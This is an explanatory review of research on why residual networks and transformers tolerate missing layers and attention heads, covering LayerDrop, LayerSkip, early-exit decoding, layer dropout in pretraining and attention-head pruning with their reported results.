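Abdi and Nahavandi present the result for the 14-layer network as support for the ensemble view. The result shows that this task does not require 110 layers in sequence, but the number of paths does not predict the errors. They count every subset of functions as a path, so the deep ResNet has 2^54 paths, the 14-layer network has 2^60, and the 8-layer network, which had the highest error, has 2^69.

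### Blocks as repeated refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, object that the ensemble view doesn't explain how the block after a deleted one can still use its input. If each block computed an entirely new representation of the image, that block would receive a kind of input it had never handled, however many paths remained. They propose that successive blocks work on the same representation. The first block roughly estimates each feature, such as the presence of an edge or a shape, and the following blocks improve the estimate.

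A ResNet for images consists of a few stages, with a change of resolution between them. According to Greff and colleagues, each stage forms a new representation, and the blocks within the stage refine it. On this account, deleting a block inside a stage gives the next block a less refined version of its usual input, which it can still use. Blocks within a stage can be reordered because they all read and write the same features, and the blocks that start a new stage matter more because they change the representation. The account also fits stochastic depth, which trains the network with a varying number of refinements and discourages them from depending on one another.

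They put the idea into a formula. If a is a block's estimate of some feature and A is the value that the stage is approaching, the estimates should be right on average over many images:

E[a − A] = 0

They checked this with 5,000 images on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks systematically underestimated the final values. Neither the small average error nor the shrinking spread is strong evidence. Batch normalisation tends to keep a block's average output near zero, as Greff and colleagues note, and that alone would make the average error small. The spread would shrink in any network that reaches its final values by small steps.

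Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) tested refinement more directly in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. When a block makes only a small change F to the stream h, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of F and the gradient of the loss at h. A block that improves the prediction should therefore change h in the direction opposite to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the average block output pointed against the gradient at every depth, most strongly in the later blocks of the deeper networks. The last few blocks mainly corrected images near the boundary between two classes, as one would expect of small adjustments.

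Jastrzębski and colleagues also deleted single blocks from four kinds of ResNet. The 110-layer network tolerated this well, as it had for Veit and colleagues. But in two networks that lacked the usual convolutions between stages, removing the first block was catastrophic, while removing most later blocks had little effect. The number of paths cannot explain this difference, because deleting any one block removes exactly half of them. The difference is instead explained by how much each block changed the stream. In those two networks, the first few blocks changed it by up to twice its own size, and the later ones changed it only slightly. They conclude that early blocks tend to build representations and later blocks tend to refine them.

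### Paths through attention heads

In a transformer, paths also differ in which head they go through at each layer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention steps. At each layer, a path goes through one of H heads or skips the layer, so a network of L layers has C(L, l) × H^l paths that pass through l heads. A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 729 paths, including 12 of length 1 and 64 of length 6.

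For these networks the output really is a sum over paths, because a head's output is a weighted average of its inputs multiplied by fixed matrices. However, the attention weights depend on everything earlier in the network, so removing a head may cause later heads to attend to different positions, which changes the surviving paths too.

Dong and colleagues proved that without residual connections and feed-forward steps, deep attention networks tend to make all tokens identical. Each layer averages the tokens together, and the more alike they become, the more evenly the next layer averages them. The proof's bound on the remaining differences is roughly cubed at every layer, so small differences vanish within a few layers. When the researchers removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, the tokens rapidly became alike. Residual connections prevent this by keeping short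 paths open, including one that skips every head and delivers the original tokens unchanged.

Dong and colleagues then trained small six-layer models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outermost points in a set. From each model they extracted random groups of paths of one length and made predictions using only the sum of those paths' outputs. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They infer that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths. The test does not fully support this, because a long path that helps only by adjusting the short paths' outputs would also look useless in isolation.

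### Averaging across the layers of language models

Large language models also tolerate the deletion of many layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most of the models' layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging. If L layers make independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as 1/L. In about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models, it fell as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3).

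If layers refined an estimate in small steps along a smooth curve, the fall would be much faster, as 1/L³, once training has converged. In small artificial networks, Liu and colleagues found roughly this rate when the function to be learned changed smoothly with depth, and 1/L when it did not. In language models, the changes made by neighbouring layers also point in largely unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth curve. Liu and colleagues consider averaging the likely explanation but cannot exclude other mechanisms that would give the same rate. Their ensemble consists of layers rather than paths, and it is close to the view of Greff and colleagues, in which each block also reduces the noise in a shared estimate.

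Liu and colleagues do not think all layers are interchangeable. The first and last layers changed the stream far more than the middle ones, and the middle layers may form groups with different functions. In one experiment, they gave the language model Pythia-12B a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, corrupted the landmark's name, and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seemed to retrieve facts about the landmark and a later one that picked out the city. Within each group, the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer, as if the function were spread across them. A model organised this way could lose one layer of a group with little effect on its output, but still fail if it lost the whole group.

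## LayerDrop, or training a transformer with layers missing

Stochastic depth makes a network more tolerant of missing layers, but Huang and colleagues did not use that tolerance. Fan and colleagues aimed for it with a method they called LayerDrop. They wanted to train one deep transformer and later cut it to whatever depth a device could run, without training a new model for each depth.

### Matching the drop rate to the target depth

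LayerDrop is a form of structured dropout that drops all of a layer's weights together. It uses the same drop rate for every layer, whereas Huang and colleagues raised the rate with depth.

With N layers and a drop rate of p, the average training step uses N(1 − p) layers. The recommended rate makes this average equal to r, the number of layers to keep after pruning:

p* = 1 − r/N

To prepare a 16-layer network for a cut to 8 layers, the drop rate should be 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. But Fan and colleagues used 0.2 in nearly all their experiments, which trains 12.8 of the 16 layers on average. They found that networks could be pruned more heavily than the formula implies. Even so, higher rates gave better results after heavy pruning, and they recommend 0.5 for very small models.

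The formula gives the number of layers to remove but not which ones. To remove a share p of the layers, Fan and colleagues usually rounded 1/p down to a whole number and dropped every layer whose position is a multiple of that number. For p = 0.5, this removes layers 2, 4, 6 and so on. For cuts of more than half, 1/p rounds down to 1, so the rule as written would remove every layer. They also tried searching for the best combination on validation data and learning a separate drop rate for each layer, but both gave only marginal gains over removing every other layer.

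At a drop rate of 0.2, a 16-layer network trains with 8 or fewer layers in only about 0.7% of steps, and with exactly the eight odd-numbered layers about once in 2.3 million steps. The pruned network is therefore almost certainly a combination of layers that never occurred in training. If it works, the tolerance learned from other combinations must carry over to this one.

### Why random dropping rewards duplicates

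Fan and colleagues write that they drop groups of weights to "induce group redundancy". To see why this should happen, suppose a network needs a function, such as matching a closing bracket to its opening one, and the loss rises by 1 whenever it is missing. The drop rate is 0.2.

| Layers that can perform the function | Share of steps in which all are missing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
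| 2 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.008 |

The second copy saves 0.16 per step on average. Training should favour it unless the layer could use the same capacity for something that saves more. The third copy saves only 0.032. At a drop rate of 0.5, the second copy saves 0.25 and the third 0.125, so a higher rate favours more copies. Without dropping, a second copy saves nothing.

The example assumes that the copies don't interfere with each other. In a residual network, two layers that do the same thing would both add their result to the stream, so later layers would have to handle a signal that is twice as strong when both are present as when one is dropped. Alternatively, the second layer could add less when the first has already added its result.

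A network can also learn to tolerate missing layers without exact copies, by spreading a function over many layers that each contribute a little. The penalty that Hayou and Ayed derived for stochastic depth favours any arrangement in which removing one block changes the output little. Fan and colleagues did not check which arrangement had formed in their networks.

### Results at full depth

LayerDrop improved several models even when all their layers were present. WikiText-103, the language-modelling test, contains about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary, and a higher score is better.

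| Test | Without LayerDrop | With LayerDrop, same depth | With LayerDrop, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.7 (16 layers) | 18.3 | 17.7 (40 layers) |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 29.3 (6 encoder layers) | 29.6 | 30.2 (12 encoder layers) |
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 40.1 (6 decoder layers) | 40.5 | 41.1 (8 decoder layers) |

The gains at the same depth are small, and the figures without LayerDrop come from earlier papers, so other differences in training may have contributed. The deeper models also had more parameters, with 423 million in the 40-layer language model and 247 million in the 16-layer one. Fan and colleagues give no result for 40 layers without LayerDrop. They could not make that comparison in translation, because training with 12 encoder layers failed to converge without LayerDrop. They note that better starting weights might also have fixed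 this.

The benefit was smaller still for RoBERTa, a 2019 version of BERT with an improved training recipe. Adding LayerDrop to the 24-layer model changed its scores on four language-understanding tests by at most 0.4 points. Dropping half the layers also nearly doubled the speed of training.

### Results after pruning

Fan and colleagues cut their 16-layer language model to 8 layers and measured a perplexity of 20.78 on the WikiText-103 validation text. Training the smaller model a little further (finetuning) lowered this only to 20.56, so it had most of its performance before any retraining. The full model's perplexity of 18.3 was measured on the test text, so comparing it with the smaller model's gives only a rough measure of how much removing the layers hurt performance.

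Ordinary transformers pruned in the same way, as a control, performed poorly. Models trained with LayerDrop and then pruned also did better than small models trained from scratch, across a range of depths in language modelling, translation and summarisation.

They repeated the comparison with the 12-layer version of RoBERTa. They also compared against DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT's outputs, a method known as distillation. In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same; in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question; and in SST-2, whether a review is positive. All scores are percentages, and all models in the table trained on the same kind of text, books and Wikipedia.

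| Model | Layers | MNLI | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 92.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained from scratch | 6 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| RoBERTa, LayerDrop and pruning | 6 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained from scratch | 3 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa, LayerDrop and pruning | 3 | 78.6 | 75.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

The pruned models did slightly better on MNLI and SST-2 than models of the same depth trained from scratch, and slightly worse on QNLI. On MRPC, the pruned model was 2.8 points ahead with six layers and 4.3 points behind with three. Pruning was about as good as training a small model from scratch, and one training run could produce models of every depth. These scores are weaker evidence that the model tolerates losing layers than the perplexity of 20.78, because Fan and colleagues finetuned each pruned model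 on the task before testing it.

### Layers that remain hard to remove

To compare individual layers, Fan and colleagues removed random sets of eight layers from the 16-layer language model and averaged the results of 20 pruned models for each layer. Perplexity was highest when the first or last layer was missing, even though training had dropped these layers as often as the others. Fan and colleagues note that the first layers process the raw input, while the last ones prepare the output for conversion into words.

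Removing a run of consecutive layers was also harmful, especially the first or last half of the network. This was worse than removing every other layer, which creates only gaps of one layer, and those occur constantly in training. Removing a half creates a gap of eight. Both patterns remove eight layers, so when each layer drops out independently, they are equally rare in training and rarity cannot explain the difference. If duplicates tend to form in neighbouring layers, removing every other layer would also usually leave one of them in place, whereas a long gap could remove both.

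Fan and colleagues also compared dropping different kinds of groups. Dropping only attention heads gave a worse perplexity than dropping layers or dropping attention and feed-forward steps separately. It also saved no time, because the heads in a layer run in parallel. However, dropping both heads and layers did better than dropping layers alone.

### Twenty-four depths from one translation model

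In *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Xiao and Zhu (2020) tested the limits of LayerDrop's tolerance for missing layers. They trained a German-to-English model with 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers on 160,000 sentence pairs, then ran it at 24 combinations of encoder and decoder depth. They also trained a separate model for each combination.

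An ordinary transformer cut to one encoder layer and one decoder layer, the smallest setting tested, scored 0.14 BLEU, which is useless as translation. A model trained with LayerDrop scored 28.50 after the same cut. The LayerDrop model had also learned from a full-size model's translations, but this is very unlikely to account for such a large gap.

A separate model of that size, with the same help, scored 31.54, so LayerDrop was still 3.04 points behind. LayerDrop did better than the separate models by 0.15 to 0.53 points at all 12 settings with at least three encoder layers and two decoder layers, and worse at the other 12. Wang and colleagues conclude that LayerDrop does badly when the share of layers removed is far from the drop rate in training.

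They give two reasons. First, random dropping spreads training over as many as 2^18, or 262,144, networks for an 18-layer model. Second, pruning uses only one fixed combination of layers for each depth. For example, there are 20 ways to keep three layers out of six, and the pruned model uses one.

They instead chose the combinations in advance and trained only those. They limited the encoder to 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 layers and the decoder to 1, 2, 3 or 6. For each depth they fixed which layers to use, spacing them out and using each layer as equally as possible across the depths. Each update added up the gradients from all 24 networks, which share one set of weights.

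This method averaged 34.95 BLEU over the 24 settings, compared with 34.51 for the separate models and 34.18 for LayerDrop. At the smallest setting, it came within 0.09 points of the separate model. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it started from a fully trained 18-layer model, while LayerDrop started from random weights. But the amount of training was similar, and the results agree with the pattern in LayerDrop's own scores, which is that a network performs best with the patterns of missing layers it was trained on.

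The choice of layers also affected the average. When Wang and colleagues divided the network into equal groups and kept the first layer of each, as LayerDrop's rule does, the average was 34.59. Keeping a middle layer from each group instead raised it to 34.90.

### Leaving a language model early

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it, and their developers have largely stopped using dropout. In experiments with BERT and with Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that training without dropout produced the most capable models. That result concerns ordinary dropout, which lowered accuracy without saving computation, whereas dropping whole layers can reduce the computation needed for both training and use.

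*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used layer dropout to make a language model rely less on its later layers, so that it could stop early when generating text. A language model normally runs every layer for every token. In one coding example, Llama 1 7B reached its final prediction for each token after an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers, so stopping exactly then would have saved at most about 26% of the computation.

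Their recipe has two parts. The first is layer dropout with a rate that rises from zero at the first layer to p(max) at the last. For layers numbered from 0 to L − 1, the rate is:

p(l) = p(max) × (2^(l/(L − 1)) − 1)

The second part is an early-exit loss. During training, the model converts the output of intermediate layers into predictions, using the same final step that follows the last layer. Errors in these predictions count towards the loss.

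Elhoushi and colleagues continued training several released models in this way. The table shows two of them before and after this training. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four answer options each.

| Measure | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity, all 32 layers | 4.32 | 4.30 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Wikipedia perplexity, first 16 layers | 1,900 | 8.12 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
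| MMLU, all 32 layers | 46.0% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| MMLU, first 16 layers | 38.9% | 40.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |

The first half of each model became far better at predicting text, though still much worse than the full model. Performance at full depth dropped more for Llama 3, which also fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Some of this loss may come from the new training text rather than the recipe, because the comparison models had no additional training.

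Layer dropout was probably less important than the early-exit loss. With p(max) at 0.1, a 32-layer model is missing only about 1.4 layers in an average step, and its top 16 layers are almost never all missing at once. Elhoushi and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch. Under ordinary training, its middle layer became drastically worse at predicting text directly as training went on. Layer dropout alone reduced this decline, and the early-exit loss prevented it.

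The first half of a model is still too inaccurate to replace the whole, but it can write drafts for the full model to check. The early layers propose several tokens one at a time, and the remaining layers check them all at once. The model keeps the tokens before the first disagreement and corrects the token where it occurs. On news summaries, Llama 2 7B drafted 12 tokens at a time with its first 8 layers, and the full model accepted 68.9% of them. This made generation 1.86 times as fast with almost no change in the quality score. Using the first 8 layers alone was even faster, but the score fell from 0.079 to 0.012. Across all tests, the speed-up from drafting ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times.

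### After LayerSkip

Many later methods skip layers to produce drafts but leave out the special training. *KnapSpec* (2026) lists SWIFT, DEL and CLaSp among those that work on any trained model. SWIFT, for example, searches during inference for a good set of layers to skip. Such methods need only limited tolerance to missing layers, because the full model catches the mistakes in a draft.

Without that check, stopping early skips few layers in recent models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an idealised rule that is given the full model's output and stops as soon as an earlier layer's output is similar enough. With a 5% loss of accuracy allowed on MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers on average, and Llama 3 8B only 0.18%.

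Wei and colleagues also devised a suitability score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity between early and final outputs. Llama 3 8B scored 0.46, and the LayerSkip version scored 0.54. Their figures don't consistently show the decline they describe across model generations. Qwen2-7B scored 0.36, while its successor Qwen3-8B scored 0.51, and GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, had the highest score at 0.59.

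*Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) compared LayerSkip with another early-exit method on two Llama 3 models. The other method was clearly faster on two of three datasets. On the third, LayerSkip was faster when the permitted accuracy loss was 2%, but not when it was 4%.

A small amount of LayerDrop late in training may not be enough to prepare a model for losing layers. In *A Rigor-Matched Audit of Periodic-Step Layer Skipping for Efficient LLM Inference*, Sikdar (2026) finetuned two small Qwen2.5 models with LayerDrop, using LoRA to train only a few added weights, and then removed a fixed set of layers. The pruned models ran 1.25 to 1.30 times as fast but solved only 1% and 6% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 18% and 41% for the unmodified models. The tests used only 100 problems at a time, and Sikdar did not tune the training for each model, so this is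 weak evidence about what LoRA could achieve. For comparison, LayerSkip trained Llama 2 on another 52 billion tokens.

### Dropping layers from the start of training

In the largest study so far, *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) trained language models with layer dropout from the beginning. They ran more than 2,400 experiments on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Unlike LayerSkip, which Elhoushi also led, the study used no early-exit loss, so its results show what layer dropout can do alone.

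They recommend starting training with a drop rate that increases linearly from zero at the first layer to p(max) at the last, then steadily lowering all the rates to zero by the end of training. Averaged over depth and time, the rate is a quarter of p(max), so a p(max) of 0.8 saves about 20% of the computation in the layers.

Whether the dropout rate rose or fell during training made a clear difference. In models with 906 million parameters and a saving of 5%, the validation loss was 1.951 with a falling rate, 1.953 without dropout, 1.961 with a constant rate and 1.979 with a rising rate. LayerSkip had used a rising rate when training from scratch. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that a falling rate helps because the network in effect becomes deeper as it learns.

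They also found that dropping whole layers gave a slightly lower loss (by at most 0.01) than dropping attention and feed-forward steps separately. Fan and colleagues had expected the reverse in very deep networks.

They trained the largest models with much higher drop rates, then tested them with every other layer skipped and no further training. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better).

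| Model | p(max) | All layers | Every other layer skipped | Last quarter skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 0 | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion parameters | 0 | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9 billion parameters | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |
| 8.2 billion parameters | 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.991 | 1.777 |

With all 40 layers, the two 3.9-billion-parameter models were almost equally good. The one trained with dropout had a slightly higher loss but did better on 7 of 11 other tests. When every other layer was skipped, the dropout model's perplexity rose from about 5.7 to 8.4, while the ordinary model's rose to about 630. This comparison repeats Fan and colleagues' control on a modern language model. Using a subset of a model's own layers to write drafts made generation 1.54 times as fast in the model trained with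 dropout and 1.02 times as fast in the ordinary one.

The pruned model did much worse than a model of roughly similar size trained from scratch. Its loss was 2.129, compared with 1.849 for the ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary model with 503 million parameters had a similar loss, 2.110. Fan and colleagues had found that pruned models could beat small ones trained from scratch. The results may differ partly because Fan and colleagues kept the drop rate constant, while here it fell to zero.

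Much tolerance survived even though the final stretch of training dropped hardly any layers. In the duplication example, a second copy has no benefit once dropping stops, but there may be little pressure to remove it, so redundancy that forms early could last.

The kind of dropping also determined the kind of tolerance. Elhoushi and colleagues tried applying dropout only to every other layer. These models coped best with skipping scattered layers, but were no better than ordinary ones at stopping early. Rates that rise with depth helped with stopping early and less with skipping. (The paper attributes the alternating pattern to Fan and colleagues, but they dropped all layers at random in training and used the alternating pattern only for pruning.)

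The models in the table were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many released models. In longer runs on smaller models, the loss at full depth stayed within about 0.5% of that of ordinary training. Elhoushi and colleagues did not measure how longer training affects tolerance to missing layers. In the earlier LayerSkip experiments, the middle layer of an ordinary model became worse at predicting text as the model trained on more tokens, which gives some reason for caution.

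## Removing attention heads from trained transformers

LayerDrop trains a transformer to tolerate losing layers. In 2019, two groups tested how many attention heads a translation model could lose without such training. Both found that most heads were dispensable in some sense. Michel and colleagues concluded that models often make little use of having many heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, concluded that a few specialised heads matter most. Michel and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged, while Voita and colleagues kept training the model as they removed heads.

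### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues used an English-to-French transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and 16 heads in every attention step. The encoder has 96 heads, and the decoder has 96 that attend to the translation so far and 96 that attend to the source sentence. They zeroed one head at a time and measured BLEU, which was 36.05 for the intact model.

Removing a single encoder head changed the BLEU score significantly (at the 1% level) for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in four of those cases the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain 0.24. With 96 tests at this level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so most of the eight effects are probably real. For most heads in BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, removing that head alone also did little damage. The effects partly carried over to other kinds of text. In both models, the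 effect of removing a head on one test set correlated at above 0.5 with the effect on a second set.

Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in one layer at a time and removed that layer's other heads. Doing this to any one of BERT's 12 layers did not significantly reduce accuracy. Most of the translation model's attention layers also needed only one head, but leaving one head in the last layer connecting the decoder to the encoder lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the full score. This figure is optimistic, because they chose the best head using the same sentences they scored it on. When they chose it on one test set and scored it on another, the loss was 18.89 BLEU.

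Voita and colleagues suggest that this step may matter so much because a decoder's lower layers mostly model the target language, while its higher layers mostly bring in the source. When they pruned a decoder, the heads that attend to the source sentence survived mainly in the higher layers, and those that attend to the translation so far survived mainly in the lower ones.

### Ranking heads by gradient

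To prune the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed to decide which heads to remove first. They could not try every combination, so they scored each head by how sensitive the loss is to its switch, ξ(h) (1 for on, 0 for off):

I(h) = average over inputs x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ(h)|

The derivative is the rate at which the loss L changes as the switch moves slightly away from 1. By the chain rule, it equals the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head therefore scores low if its output is small, or if slightly weakening it hardly affects the loss.

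The absolute value prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose turning a head down would raise the loss on half of the inputs and lower it by the same amount on the rest. Without the absolute value, the head would score zero even though it affects every prediction.

One forward and one backward pass through the data give a score for every head, whereas ablating the translation model's heads one at a time takes 288 separate tests. The score is only an estimate, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in a head's switch to the head's complete removal. It also describes a model in which all the other heads are still on.

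Michel and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest gradient scores first, a tenth of the total at a time. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell sharply, or roughly 58 heads in each. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a review is positive, BERT could lose up to 60%. Ordering the heads by how much performance dropped when each was removed alone gave worse results than the gradient score, even though it measures the effect of removal directly.

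Removing half of BERT's attention heads made it 17.5% faster when it processed 16 or more examples at once, but hardly any faster when it processed them one at a time.

### Why single removals do not add up

Most of the translation model's encoder heads could be removed individually without much harm, but only about a fifth of all its heads could be removed together. Redundancy can produce this gap. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that if two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both has a large one.

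Suppose 96 heads form 32 groups of three interchangeable heads. Every head would look unnecessary if tested by removing it alone. But at most 64 could be removed together, and only if one were left in each group. Removing 48 heads at random would eliminate all three heads in about four groups.

Small losses can also accumulate. A drop of 0.1 BLEU was too small to be significant in the single-head tests, but 50 such drops would total 5 BLEU if they simply added up. The combined loss may be even larger, because every removal also changes the input to later layers.

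### Learning a gate for each head

Voita and colleagues used a smaller transformer with 48 encoder heads, eight in each of six layers, and first looked for heads with recognisable roles. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was the previous or the next token. They called a head syntactic if it connected words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance between such words. In one English-to-Russian model, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule. One head in the first layer tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

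"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention: Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting ..." tested which heads the model needed by multiplying each head's output by a gate, g, whose value was learned during training. Ideally, the training loss would include a fixed penalty, λ, for every nonzero gate. The number of nonzero gates is called the L0 norm. But training follows gradients, and this count has no useful gradient. It stays the same when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7, then drops by one when the gate reaches 0.

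Voita and colleagues therefore made the gates random. For every batch of sentences, they drew each gate's value from its own distribution, with parameters learned during training. Each draw started as a number between 0 and 1. They stretched this range a little at both ends, say to between −0.1 and 1.1, then set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

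A gate drawn from this distribution, called the Hard Concrete distribution, has a certain probability of being completely shut. Unlike a count, that probability changes smoothly with the parameters, so it can go into the loss:

total loss = translation loss + λ Σ (1 − P(g(i) = 0))

The sum is the expected number of gates that are not shut. A larger λ shuts more gates. By the end of training, almost every gate was practically certain to be fully open or fully shut, so Voita and colleagues could set each gate to 1 or 0 and use the model as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

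This method handles duplicate heads better than removing each head on its own does. If two heads perform the same function, closing one head's gate lowers the penalty by λ and barely raises the translation loss. The other head is then necessary, and its gate should stay open as long as losing it would raise the translation loss by more than λ.

On a standard English-to-Russian dataset, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25. That left four heads across six encoder layers, so at least two layers had none and could not move information between words.

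### How functions move during pruning

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and kept training the encoder while the gates on its heads closed. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the removed heads, but the remaining encoder heads still could. With 17 heads left in the subtitle model, all the roles the team had identified were still present. With fewer, some heads combined several roles. For example, positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

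The result therefore shows that ten heads can be enough for the encoder once training has adapted them. The other 38 may still have been useful in the original model. Michel and colleagues' results suggest how much this adaptation matters. When they pruned only the encoder's heads, keeping 20% without further training, BLEU fell by about 6 points to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept 21% and lost 0.15 points after further training. The two studies also used different models, languages and ways of choosing heads, so the extra training may not explain the whole gap.

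Positional and syntactic heads were pruned last, which Voita and colleagues interpret as confirmation that these heads are the most important. It may also mean that their functions are hard to relearn. If any head could quickly learn a function, the model could lose the head that originally performed it without much lasting harm.

The random gates may also have helped the model adapt. Until a gate settles, its head is present for some batches and missing for others, much as in DropHead, which randomly drops heads during training.

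Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the encoder and decoder, then trained new models from random weights with only the heads that remained after pruning. The full model scored 29.6 BLEU.

| Heads left in total | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch | Encoder heads left | Decoder heads left | Encoder–decoder heads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 14 | 31 | 30 |
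| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 12 | 21 | 25 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

The encoder lost its heads fastest, and the heads connecting the decoder to the encoder lasted longest, as the single-head tests of Michel and colleagues would suggest. The models trained from scratch scored up to half a point lower, so heads that a trained model can do without seem to help somewhat during training.

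### Gates on a frozen model

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates on the attention heads of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and froze all the models' own weights. Because no head could learn a new function, any spare capacity the researchers found was already in the trained models.

They fitted the gates to a task, then fitted them twice more from that starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. If a gate stays open despite the push towards 0, its head helps with the task. If it stays shut despite the push towards 1, the head interferes. If it follows the push both times, the head is irrelevant.

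About 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 65% to commonsense questions, but only 39% to mathematics problems. Voita and colleagues removed similarly large shares, although each set of gates here applies only to the task it was fitted to.

Which heads counted as helpful depended heavily on the random seed. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten seeds. On the syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads were helpful in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were helpful in all ten. They conclude that a model contains many groups of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. One would expect this if heads came in interchangeable groups, as in the example with 32 groups of three. In mathematics, 18% to 38% of heads were helpful in every run, so the model had fewer alternatives there.

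### Heads and hidden features

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) uses a theoretical model to relate the number of spare heads to what the network has to learn. The model is a single attention layer that averages the outputs of H heads. Each input is a short sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and the layer has to output that vector. The signal combines F fixed directions, the hidden features, in proportions that vary between sequences.

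When the vectors are very long, a small set of equations describes the whole course of training. If the signal has a nonzero average, all the heads first move towards it together. They then separate and learn the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Michel and colleagues had observed a somewhat similar change in a small German-to-English model. After one or two passes through the training data, its heads were all about equally important. From the tenth pass, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

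Sagitova and colleagues pruned the trained layer greedily, rescaling the output after each removal. For two types of signal, the number of heads they could remove without much loss was close to:

H − F

With eight heads and three features, about five heads could be removed. Sagitova and colleagues observed this relation in simulations but did not prove it. Under standard attention, the heads learned mixtures of features, so the relation does not mean that each remaining head handles one feature.

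The spare heads in this model do some harm. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it copies something even when no vector matches its query, and this adds noise to the average. Versions of attention that let a head contribute almost nothing had lower errors.

The formula cannot predict how many heads could be removed from Llama, because the model has only one layer and no residual connections, and nobody knows how many features a real language model uses. It does suggest that fewer heads should be removable when the task is harder, which would fit the difference Nam and colleagues found between syntax and mathematics.

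### Heads that share keys and values

In the translation models of 2019, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many newer language models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *QK-Wanda* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1-8B, whose layers have 32 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so four query heads share each key head and value head. Sharing keys and values saves memory because a model has to store them for all previous tokens while it generates text.

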